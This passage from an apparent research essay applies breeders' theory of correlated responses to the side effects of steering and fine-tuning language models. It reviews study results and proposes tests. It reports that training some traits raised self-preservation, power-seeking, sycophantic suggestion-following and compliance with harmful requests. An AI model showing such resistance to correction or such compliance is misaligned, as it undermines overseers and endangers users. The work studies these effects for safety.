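Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant link, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007. Some effects in Gemma-3-4B were much larger:

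| Steered behavior | Measured behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Focusing on a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy copywriting | −0.89 |

The matrix is fairly reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99 percent of the 100 largest effects had the same sign in both halves. Its dependence on a judge model is a bigger weakness. A second judge model mostly agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

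### One main axis

A single axis explains about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix for all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and punchy and minimal answers are at the other. So much of a steering vector's effect, whatever its target, is to make answers more elaborate or more terse.

The paper also reports that the matrix has 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, which at first looks inconsistent. It measures these with the participation ratio, 1 / Σp_k², where p_k is the share of variance explained by axis k. The ratio equals 5 if five axes explain 20 percent each. It can't exceed 2.44 if one axis explains 64 percent, because the sum is then at least 0.41.

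Ong and colleagues' appendix explains the discrepancy. The 64 percent figure is for the original matrix, which has a participation ratio of 2.27 to 2.32. They calculated the higher ratios after rescaling every measured behavior to have the same variance, so that easily moved behaviors such as initiative no longer dominated. By the same formula, the main axis of the rescaled matrix can explain at most 47 percent of its variance.

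This also affects the comparison with ordinary text. The researchers had the judge score 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model and calculated how the 67 behaviors correlated across answers. Correlations put all behaviors on the same scale, so the fair comparison is with the rescaled matrix:

| | Steering, original scale | Steering, rescaled | Unsteered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the main axis | 64–65% | at most 47% | 8.6–10.0% |
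| Effective dimensions | 2.3 | 4.6–4.9 | 28.9–31.9 |

The contrast remains large. Noise may explain some of it, since each entry in the steering matrix averages 1,920 answers, while the correlations use individual answers. But noise in individual answers can't easily explain why the two main axes hardly resemble each other, with rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between their weights on the behaviors.

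Ong and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of Cheverud's conjecture. For 26 steered behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, they checked whether two behaviors that receive similar scores in ordinary text also affect each other under steering. On behaviors left out of the fit, similarity explained none of the variance in these effects (R² = −0.014, slightly worse than always guessing the average). The test had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a relationship that explained 4 percent of the variance.

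This failure is less surprising given the formula for r_P. Like clones, answers sampled from one model have a heritability of zero, so their phenotypic correlation equals r_E and gives no information about r_A. Released models have different parameters, so correlations across them would test the conjecture more fairly.

The main axis isn't just a product of the judge rewarding long answers, since it explained even more of the variance, 71 to 76 percent, after the researchers removed the usual relationship between length and score. But it accounts for less than half of the squared size of roughly half the significant effects, and 80 to 85 percent of significant effects keep their sign after its removal. On the Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviors lie outside it. A forecaster who kept only the main axis would therefore miss many of the side effects that matter most, the same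 problem breeders face when they choose too low a rank.

### Forecasting the matrix without steering

Cosine similarity between steering vectors is a common but poor predictor of which behaviors move together. It is used on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects, but on behaviors left out of the fit, it explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the matrix. The best of several variants reached 23 percent, but the best variant differed between models, so a forecaster wouldn't know which to use. Similarity fails partly because it is the same in both directions, whereas steering A sometimes raises B while steering B lowers A. Developers use similarity to the refusal vector as a safety check, but it had no positive correlation with the actual effect on refusal.

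Ong and colleagues' alternative needs only ordinary answers from the unsteered model. First they fit a probe for each behavior, a weighted sum of activations at a later layer that predicts the judge's score. Then they fit a matrix, W, that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier. The forecast effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

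M̂_ij = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

where v_i is the steering vector, r_j is the probe and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. W carries the vector forward through the model, and the probe reads off the result.

They tested the method on behaviors whose measured effects it had not seen, either as the steered behavior or as the measured one. The table gives the range of average Spearman correlations across the three models, for the 37 to 46 behaviors that had reliable probes:

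| Method | New steered behavior | New measured behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Propagation (W and probe) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Probe applied to the real shift after steering | 0.33–0.45 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured behavior | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

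Propagation predicts better than cosine similarity but leaves much room for improvement. Steering the model and applying the same probes to the result is hardly better, so most of the error comes from the probes. Refitting the probes using measured effects from other steered behaviors raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. The refitted probes no longer forecast from ordinary text alone, but their improvement suggests that steering some of the behaviors could greatly improve forecasts for the rest.

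Propagation got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time for the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, at 66 to 75 percent, and the difference could be due to chance, but cosine similarity can't make forecasts for behaviors without a steering vector. Propagation identified only about a fifth of the effects that were actually in the largest tenth, but it got the sign right for at least 90 percent of the ones it identified.

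It was worse at finding them than a much simpler rule, which ranks behaviors by how much they moved when the researchers steered other behaviors. The measured behavior alone explains 34 to 49 percent of the variance in effect size, while the steered behavior alone explains only 5 to 15 percent. Similarly, in the two-trait formula, the genetic spread in Y scales every correlated response in Y, whichever trait the breeder selects, while r_A gives the sign for a particular pair. The steered behavior may matter less partly because the researchers adjusted each vector's strength to keep the text coherent, which limited the most disruptive vectors.

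### From steering to fine-tuning

How much of this applies to fine-tuning depends on the part of the matrix. Let H contain the rates at which behavior scores change with the activations at one layer. A weak steering vector v changes the scores by Hv. If fine-tuning shifted the activations at that layer by about the same vector d on every prompt, and left the later layers unchanged, it would change the scores by Hd. H is the same in both cases, so behaviors that steering moves easily should also be easy to move by training.

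The individual entries are less likely to carry over to fine-tuning, because they also depend on v. Training a model on concise answers may not shift its activations in the same direction as a steering vector for conciseness. Fine-tuning also changes many layers, including those assumed to be fixed in H. Its effects can vary with the prompt, whereas Ong and colleagues added the same vector at every token. The main axis could also be partly a product of steering, if most vectors made from contrasting prompts include some elaboration or terseness.

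A researcher could avoid borrowing the entries by replacing the steering vector in the forecast with an estimate of d. One candidate is the activation difference from *Persona Vectors*, which is available before training but requires running the model on the data. Passing it through W and the probes would give a forecast for every behavior on the list. Because the difference describes the whole dataset, the forecast would also include traits that the developer never thought to measure in the training answers.

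## Forecasts tested on fine-tuned models

Testing forecasts of side effects requires many fine-tuned models scored on the same traits. Two studies from October 2026 trained such sets of models and compared the results with forecasts. Neither used Lande's equation, but they come closest to testing it.

### Twenty-four traits in three models

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits from personality psychology and AI safety, including agreeableness, narcissism, sycophancy and power-seeking. They tried four ways of making a model show more of a trait: an instruction in the system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and GRPO with the judge's score for the trait as the reward. They tested these methods on Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so they ran ten combinations of method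 and model for each trait, or 240 runs in total.

An answer written to show one trait usually shows others too. To limit this, the researchers had a judge model score every example answer on all the other traits. They then removed or rewrote questions whose answers differed too much on any of those traits.

To stretch the ends of the judge's scale, as mentioned earlier, they convert each score s to log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]. They average this over the test questions for trait B and divide by its standard deviation across questions and versions of the model. Call the result z_B. The effect of training for trait A on trait B is then

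effect(A→B) = z_B after training for A − z_B before

If the standard deviation is 2, a rise in the judge's score from 50 to 54 counts as 0.08, and a rise from 95 to 99 counts as 0.67.

The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait moved by less than 0.2 in the intended direction. Ten of these were supervised fine-tuning runs. Training for neuroticism failed in all three models. Training for agreeableness, care about the user and care about animals failed in both chat models, perhaps because those models already scored high on these traits. The exclusion makes sense for studying side effects, but a developer can't know beforehand which runs will fail, and a failed run can still have side effects.

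In the remaining runs, plus 21 that trained a trait downward, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. The median ratio was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. In the breeders' two-trait formula, the correlated response divided by the direct one, both in standard deviations, is r_A × h_Y / h_X, which reduces to the genetic correlation r_A if the two traits are equally easy to change. In that case, the fine-tuning counterpart of r_A would average about 0.27, ignoring its sign, but noise and generic drift both inflate that figure.

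### What predicted the side effects

The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, across all pairs of traits and all three models:

| Forecast | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Generic drift (the average side effect of training for other traits) | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
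| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Human personality correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 |

Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers could test system prompts on only two of the models, and they scored some forecasts on the downward runs as well.

Using a system prompt is the most practical of the better forecasting methods because it requires no training. A developer can instruct the model to be warm, score its other traits, and use the changes as a rough forecast of what warmth training would do. Putting examples in the prompt was less dependable, predicting the effects of fine-tuning well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for the chat version of Qwen (0.16).

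Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions and judging criteria but not the results. The researchers gave it ten different sets of instructions, most of them based on a theory of how models generalize, such as the persona account. Its forecasts scored from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory-based instructions clearly did better than letting it choose its own method. Repeating one set of instructions gave scores from 0.29 to 0.35, so chance explains some of the differences.

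When asked whether training them for one trait would raise, lower or not affect another, the models predicted the right direction 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for one of Claude's better forecasts. In the larger test by Chen and colleagues, models forecasting their own failures had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

### Human personality as a guide

If models learn their characters from human text, traits that go together in people might also go together in models. Hunter and colleagues matched the 24 traits to constructs from personality research and had Claude turn published human correlations into a full table of forecasts. In people, for example, narcissism correlates at about −0.4 with honesty-humility, a trait that combines sincerity and modesty. The equivalent in breeding would be to use trait records from one species to forecast the response to selection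 in another.

The forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured side effects, and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest evidence in humans. They worked best for effects on narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, where correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.71. For effects on self-preservation, which has no clear human counterpart, the correlation was −0.14. The forecasts also missed some large effects. Training models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, when almost no change was forecast.

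The side effects of cooperation training tended to be the opposite of those in the human-based forecast. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, but the trained models became less agreeable (−0.52), less caring toward the user (−0.52), more punitive (+0.62) and more compliant with harmful requests (+0.84). Across all the side effects of this training, the correlation between forecast and outcome was −0.44.

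Other harmless-looking traits also had worrying side effects. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to reason from moral rules raised it by 0.57. Training them to take risks raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65. These are among the largest of hundreds of effects, each measured in a single run per model, so repeating the experiment would probably give smaller numbers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain them, though, because each had the same sign in all three models.

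### Generic drift and neutral data

The drift forecast ignores which trait a developer is training. For example, it forecasts the effect of cooperation training on sycophancy by averaging the changes in sycophancy after training the same model for each other trait. This forecast still outperformed Claude, so much of what looks like a side effect of cooperation training would also have happened if the model had been trained for a different trait.

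Breeders deal with this problem by keeping an unselected line and subtracting its changes from those of the selected line. Hunter and colleagues made a similar control by training three copies of each model on data built like the other datasets but not designed to bring out any trait. The table shows both possible corrections applied to cooperation training. The cooperation figures are averages over three models and the others are for Qwen3.5-9B alone, so the differences are only illustrative.

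| | Compliance with harmful requests | Care about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation training | +0.84 | −0.52 |
| Neutral data | +0.15 | −0.34 |
| Generic drift | +0.56 | −0.99 |
| Cooperation minus neutral data | +0.69 | −0.18 |
| Cooperation minus generic drift | +0.28 | +0.47 |

If Qwen's results are typical, cooperation training increases compliance, but by much less than the raw figure. Models trained to cooperate showed less care about the user than untrained models but more than models trained for other traits. The second comparison is closer to what we would expect from human psychology.

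The two baselines differ because the average training run includes some selection. In the equation, the average response is G times the average β, which is zero only if the traits on the list balance out. They include narcissism, spitefulness, punitiveness and power-seeking, and training for several of these could plausibly reduce care about the user. Neutral data is therefore closer to an unselected line, although drift is the better forecast for another trait on the list.

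Across the 24 traits, Qwen's drift also had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. The correlation fell to 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. If so, a developer could forecast part of the drift by scoring a model and its base version on the same traits, without doing any fine-tuning.

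An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in model activations. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for different traits and measured how each copy's activations shifted on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, and a single shared direction accounted for about half the length of each shift.

Neutral data can also carry the traits of the model that wrote it. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from three other models, none of which was told to show any trait. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's changes correlated at 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, and the Nemotron result was no better than chance. This pattern is expected if selection comes from the gap between the training answers and the model's own. A control dataset should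 therefore come from the same model as the data being tested.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared models trained on harmful medical advice with control models trained on correct medical advice, so the topic and format stayed the same. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, and varied the share of harmful advice to find how small a change the test could detect.

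Chen and colleagues used drift to set a threshold instead of subtracting it. They fine-tuned each model on six sets of factual questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy and law, and calculated the average change in each kind of failure. They counted an increase only if it exceeded that average by a number of standard deviations chosen for each model so that, on average, no more than 5 percent of results from harmless datasets would count.

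Forecasting the total amount of drift is a separate problem. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method for choosing training examples that should change a model's other outputs as little as possible. The method forecasts this drift from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the parameters. Its selections had the lowest forecast drift for all five models tested, but the lowest measured drift for only two.

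### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of factors behind 19 of the traits. They pooled the successful runs from every method, which gave 73 to 89 versions of each model, and found three factors that explain about half the variance:

| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | |
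| 2 | Agreeableness, care about the user, care about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical. But the models had the same training data, which could partly explain the agreement. And as the two-parameter model showed, correlations across fine-tuned models generally differ from G.

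Self-preservation barely loads on any of the three factors (its largest loading is −0.07). But training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than it raised any other worrying trait. A forecast based only on these three factors would miss those increases.

### Sixty-six values in four base models

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and keeping quiet about personal political opinions. The researchers trained two Olmo and two Qwen base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, toward one value at a time.

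For supervised fine-tuning, a language model wrote 5,000 conversations that demonstrated each value. For DPO, the researchers searched public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer followed a value more closely than the other. They found enough for 49 of the 66 values, with 4,000 pairs each. Before DPO, they taught the base models to follow instructions, using examples unrelated to any of the values.

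The test had 11,188 scenarios, each forcing a choice between two values. A judge model scored how well each choice followed a value, and the researchers averaged these scores to get a, between 0 and 1. If training changes this average from a to a′, the transfer score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the average rises

(a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so it scores 0.25. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 loses a quarter of the starting value, so it scores −0.25. Training on each of 49 values and scoring all 66 each time gives a 49-by-66 matrix for each of the eight combinations of model and method.

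In the matrix for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score for the trained value was 0.33, and the average size of the other scores was 0.18. Side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect, compared with about a quarter in Hunter and colleagues' study. The two studies used different scales, and the scenarios may inflate the Qwen ratio because choosing one value usually means giving up the other.

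The eight matrices resembled each other, with an average correlation of 0.76, but this average combines two very different groups:

| Comparison | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Different models, same method and data | 0.87–0.94 |
| DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same model | 0.60–0.69 |
| DPO and supervised fine-tuning on different models | 0.58–0.68 |

Changing the model made little difference. Changing the method and data made much more, even when the model stayed the same.

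To forecast the matrices, Liu and colleagues had each base model write answers for and against each value, and made a persona vector from those answers. The forecast for a pair of values was the cosine similarity between their vectors. Forecasts from the best methods that used activations had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured matrices, compared with 0.05 for forecasts based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Forecasts that compared the text of the example answers had a correlation between these two. The descriptions evidently omit most of the information needed for the forecast, which fits the earlier evidence that similar-sounding traits can have very different side effects.

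A correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained. The researchers estimate that this kind of forecast could reach at most 0.89, because it gives the same value in both directions. For DPO, making the persona vectors from the actual training pairs helped only slightly.

These forecasts also do not separate specific side effects from generic drift. The supervised fine-tuning runs started from base models, so each one also taught the model to answer like an assistant, which could explain some of the agreement between models. This is a smaller problem for DPO, because those models could already follow instructions, but the researchers did not subtract the effect of DPO on neutral data.

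### The two studies in the equation's terms

Each row of these matrices is the response to one dataset, so it corresponds to Gβ in Lande's equation. It corresponds to a row of G only if the dataset selects for a single trait.

GRPO comes closest to meeting that condition. In Hunter and colleagues' GRPO runs, the reward was the judge's score for a single trait, so β has one nonzero entry by design, as in the derivation for one training step. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers also differ from the model's own in unintended ways. This may be one reason GRPO's results predicted those of supervised fine-tuning at only 0.42. It might also explain why GRPO's side effects were closer to equal in both directions, as a covariance matrix requires.

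Using one model's results to forecast another's resembles applying a G estimated in one population to another, which breeders are wary of doing because genetic variances depend on the population. The correlations of 0.71 and of 0.87 to 0.94 suggest that language models differ less than this concern might lead one to expect. However, two of Hunter and colleagues' three models are the same model before and after chat training. Links can also depend on a model's training history. *Behavioral Couplings* describes links that researchers created by training on invented documents.

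Both studies also trained every model on the same data, so they transferred the whole product, Gβ, between models only for datasets they had already tried. Neither study tested whether a borrowed G works with a new β, which is how a breeder would want to use it. The comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning suggests that this would be harder. In that comparison, the model and the intended value stayed the same, but the correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.69.

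Generic drift can't account for all of the agreement between Hunter and colleagues' models. Suppose the other models' results predict side effects at 0.71 and drift predicts them at 0.58, over the same pairs of traits. However much the two forecasts overlap, the partial correlation for the other models, with drift held constant, must be at least

√[(0.71² − 0.58²) / (1 − 0.58²)] ≈ 0.50

The models also share side effects that are specific to the training data. The calculation can't show whether these effects come from similar links between traits or from quirks of the examples that affect every model alike.

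### The test still missing

Testing Lande's equation directly would require estimating G and β separately, then using them to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning on new datasets. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) came close by applying the Price equation to GRPO. The paper treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. The pair's relative fitness, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait whose score s depends only on the text, the average changes by Cov(ω, s).

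In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer from the user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every suggestion, even wrong ones. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, it did not. The final changes calculated from the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured ones. In the first group of runs, following the suggestion probably brought more reward than guessing, since a random guess among four options is right only 25 percent of the time. In breeders' terms, this looks like direct selection for following suggestions, a trait that becomes harmful when the suggestions are wrong.

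These calculations are not forecasts, because ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and mention Lande's assumptions as one possible way to forecast a whole training run. In a second experiment, they made a rough forecast of direction by picking 15 internal features of another Qwen model and measuring each one's correlation with the reward before training. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active during training, those with a negative one became less active, and those with a correlation near zero ended close to where they started.

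A full test could have five steps:

1. Fine-tune copies of one model on datasets for many traits, with several datasets per trait, and score every copy on every trait.
2. Train other copies on neutral data from the same source and subtract their average change.
3. Estimate β for each dataset from its answers and the original model's answers, then find the G that best fits the measured changes.
4. Estimate β for new datasets in the same way and publish the forecasts, Gβ, before training on them.
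5. Fine-tune on the new datasets, subtract the neutral change again and compare what remains with the forecasts.

The third step needs a lot of data because a G matrix for 24 traits has 576 entries, or 300 distinct ones if it is symmetric. Hunter and colleagues have 26 to 30 successful supervised fine-tuning runs per model, each with 24 scores, or 624 to 720 numbers per model. That is barely enough, especially since some runs train the same trait in opposite directions. Researchers would need more runs or a penalty like the ones breeders use to stabilize their estimates.

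The forecasts should at least beat a prediction of no change beyond drift. Comparing them with forecasts that use only the diagonal of G would show whether the links between traits improve accuracy, much as Zu and colleagues separated direct from correlated responses in plants. A harder standard would be to beat predictions taken from another model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Researchers should also repeat some runs with different random seeds, because otherwise they can't tell a bad forecast from a noisy measurement.

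*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* expresses an increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest increase possible. This works well for increases, but a fall from 90 to 80 percent would score −1, and a fall from 90 to 40 percent would score −5. Liu and colleagues changed a similar formula because it gave scores as low as −6.20. Hunter and colleagues' scale suits a linear equation better because it treats increases and decreases alike and keeps forecast rates from exceeding 100 percent. Rank correlations ignore the size of changes, so researchers should also plot measured changes against forecasts and check that the slope is close to 1.

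The thousands of datasets from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* could supply new cases, but a search selected them for effects that are hard to predict, so the test would also need ordinary datasets. Liu and colleagues have already trained 64 models on six values at once, to study how well the models stick to those values under pressure. Scoring these models on all 66 values would show whether the side effects of training on single values add up, as a linear equation requires, without requiring an estimate of β.

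A smaller test could start with Hunter and colleagues' published data. Their GRPO results, minus the changes from a control run with random rewards, would supply G. To estimate β for supervised fine-tuning, a judge could score the 50 example answers for each trait, along with the original model's answers to the same questions. The GRPO results currently predict those of supervised fine-tuning at 0.42, assuming that the examples for each trait select only for that trait. If the equation is useful, replacing that assumption with an estimated β should improve the forecast, including the part that remains after subtracting drift.

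## Whether the link is equal in both directions

Researchers can check one prediction of Lande's equation without estimating the matrix G. Because G is symmetric, a unit of selection pressure on warmth should change flattery exactly as much as a unit of pressure on flattery changes warmth.

In breeding, the link is equal in both directions because the covariance between two traits does not depend on their order. The counterpart in fine-tuning, JCJᵀ, is symmetric whenever the optimizer's matrix C is symmetric.

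### What a symmetric matrix allows

Two side effects can differ in size even if G is symmetric, because experiments record how far scores move, not how much pressure the training applied. Suppose warmth (A) is easy to change, with a variance of 0.8 in G, flattery (B) is harder to change, with a variance of 0.2, and their covariance is 0.2. Raising warmth by 1 takes a pressure of 1.25 and raises flattery by 0.25. Raising flattery by 1 takes a pressure of 5 and raises warmth by 1, which is four times as large a side effect. In general, the side effect per unit of direct response is G_AB / G_AA when training changes A and G_AB / G_BB when it changes B.

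The two ratios must, however, have the same sign as G_AB, and therefore as each other, because variances are positive. If each run put pressure only on its own trait, no symmetric G can fit a result in which training for warmth raises flattery but training for flattery lowers warmth.

A difference in effect size between the two directions is therefore weak evidence against the equation. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one combination of task and language at a time and found strongly asymmetric gains. Some targets improved after training on many different sources, while others hardly changed. The targets that improved may just have scores that change easily.

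Comparing three traits, A, B and C, can also test the sizes of the effects. One product is the effect of training A on B, times that of training B on C, times that of training C on A. The other uses the reverse effects, A on C, C on B and B on A. Each run's unknown pressure appears once in each product, so the two products must be equal if G is symmetric. The test is demanding because each product combines three noisy measurements, and no published study appears to have tried it.

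### Two-way selection in breeding

Breeders test symmetry by selecting one line for one trait and a second line for another, then measuring both traits in both lines. The two-trait formula implies that equally strong selection should produce the same correlated response, in standard deviations, in either line. Bohren and colleagues point out that the response should also be the same size whether the breeder selects for higher or lower values of a trait.

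In some experiments, the estimates from the two directions nearly agree. In 1962 Siegel reported four generations of selection on chickens' body weight and breast angle. The estimated genetic correlation was about 0.55 from the lines selected for weight and 0.45 from those selected for angle. The estimates from Falconer's mice, described earlier, were almost equal for four generations and very different afterward.

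Bohren and colleagues explain how a link that is equal in both directions can become unequal. For example, one gene might have a variant that raises both traits, and another a variant that raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2. If all effects have size 1, the first gene adds 2q(1 − q) to the covariance and the second subtracts 2q(1 − q), where q is the frequency of that gene's variant. At frequencies of 0.5 and 0.2, the contributions are 0.50 and −0.32, for a covariance of 0.18.

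Selection for trait 1 makes both variants more common. If their frequencies reach 0.8 and 0.5, the covariance becomes 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. Selection for trait 2 makes the first variant more common and the second rarer. If their frequencies reach 0.8 and 0.05, the covariance is about 0.22. G is still symmetric within each line, but it now differs between the lines.

In a simulation with these starting frequencies, nine generations of selection on trait 1 lowered trait 2 by 0.39 standard deviations. Equally strong selection on trait 2 raised trait 1 by 0.38. A breeder using the original covariance would have predicted an increase in both cases.

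Bohren and colleagues conclude that symmetry in an experiment is "perhaps more surprising than asymmetry". They expect asymmetry to develop more slowly when many genes affect the traits, but genes with large effects can cause it in the first generation. Asymmetry can also have causes outside the equation. *Eggspot Number and Sexual Selection in the Cichlid Fish Astatotilapia burtoni* lists random drift, inbreeding and unmeasured natural selection among the usual explanations for unequal responses to upward and downward selection.

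### Mirrored effects in language models

Hunter and colleagues tested for symmetry because, if it held, a developer could train a model to seek power, see which harmless traits rose with it, and expect training for those traits to increase power-seeking. The researchers used how training for trait B changed trait A to forecast how training for A would change B. For GRPO, these forecasts had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the measured effects, nearly as high as the 0.63 for forecasts from GRPO on the other models. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18.

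Some of the links were much stronger in one direction. Supervised training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. The signs agree, so a symmetric G could produce these numbers. But the honesty-humility examples would have to apply about seven times as much pressure as the narcissism examples, which seems unlikely because both datasets contain 50 answers.

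Liu and colleagues did not report how well mirrored effects agree. Their limit of 0.89 for symmetric forecasts may overstate the symmetry, because it comes from correlating each matrix with a symmetrized version of itself. If they symmetrized in the usual way, by averaging each entry with its mirror image, even a matrix of random numbers would score about 0.71, because each entry makes up half of the average it is compared with.

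If mirrored entries have a correlation of r, this score is √[(1 + r) / 2], so a score of 0.89 implies that r is about 0.58. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but approximate for the rank correlations that Liu and colleagues used. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of instruction-tuning data, measures the asymmetric part with the matching formula, √[(1 − r) / 2], which also gives about 0.71 for independent noise.

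The clearest violations of symmetry come from steering. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, Ong and colleagues found that 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

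A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to be significant together, confirmed all 39 of these pairs in the first model, 89 of the 90 with enough data in the second and 46 of 53 in the third. When the researchers split the prompts in half at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95 percent of the time.

Ong and colleagues also calculated how much of the matrix's total squared size comes from differences between mirrored entries. The share was 35 to 41 percent. They do not treat this as evidence of asymmetry, partly because the calculation includes each behavior's effect on itself, which lowers the share. Since the direction of that bias is known, the figures still set a rough upper limit on the correlation between mirrored effects:

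| Method | Correlation between mirrored effects |
|---|---|
| GRPO (Hunter and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples (Hunter and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| DPO (Liu and colleagues) | about 0.62–0.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples (Liu and colleagues) | about 0.48–0.51 |
| Steering (Ong and colleagues) | at most about 0.2–0.3 |

The figures for Liu and colleagues and for steering are calculations from published numbers, not results that the researchers reported.

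### Rewarding a score or imitating examples

The derivation for one training step may explain why GRPO was more symmetric than supervised fine-tuning, although no study appears to have tested this. When training directly optimizes the score for trait A, it moves the parameters along that score's gradient, J_A. The effect on B is then J_B C J_Aᵀ, which stays the same if A and B are swapped.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of trait A follows the gradient of the example answers, g_A, so its effect on trait B is J_B C g_A. Fine-tuning on examples of trait B changes trait A by J_A C g_B. The two effects will generally differ unless the examples for each trait push the parameters along that trait's own gradient.

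In the two-parameter model used earlier, rewarding warmth raises agreement with false beliefs exactly as much as rewarding agreement raises warmth. Suppose a developer trains on warm answers that also happen to be short, and this raises the parameter a by 0.03 and lowers b by 0.02. Warmth rises by 0.04, terseness rises by 0.07 and agreement falls by 0.01. Training on examples of agreement raises a by 0.01 and b by 0.02, so agreement rises by 0.05 and warmth by 0.04. The side effect on agreement in the first case and the side effect on warmth in the second therefore have opposite signs, even though JJᵀ is symmetric.

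The same arithmetic applies to steering, which changes activations instead of parameters. A vector can strengthen a behavior without pointing in the direction that increases the behavior's score fastest.

Asymmetry after supervised fine-tuning may arise because the examples reward several traits at once, as the short, warm answers do, so it doesn't refute Lande's equation. The symmetry test gives a clear result only when the researcher knows which trait the training rewards.

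Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO uses the judge's score as the objective, but DPO comes closer. Its paired answers differ on the chosen value, so features that both answers share largely cancel. DPO gave more symmetric results than supervised fine-tuning in all four models, as the explanation predicts.

Their supervised fine-tuning was still much more symmetric than Hunter and colleagues'. Accidental features may have averaged out better over 5,000 examples, but that is a guess made after seeing the result. The test could also add some symmetry, because a scenario that forces a choice between two values counts toward both scores. This effect should be small, since each pair of values shares only five or six scenarios on average, out of the roughly 340 that determine a value's score.

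### Noise, drift and large steps

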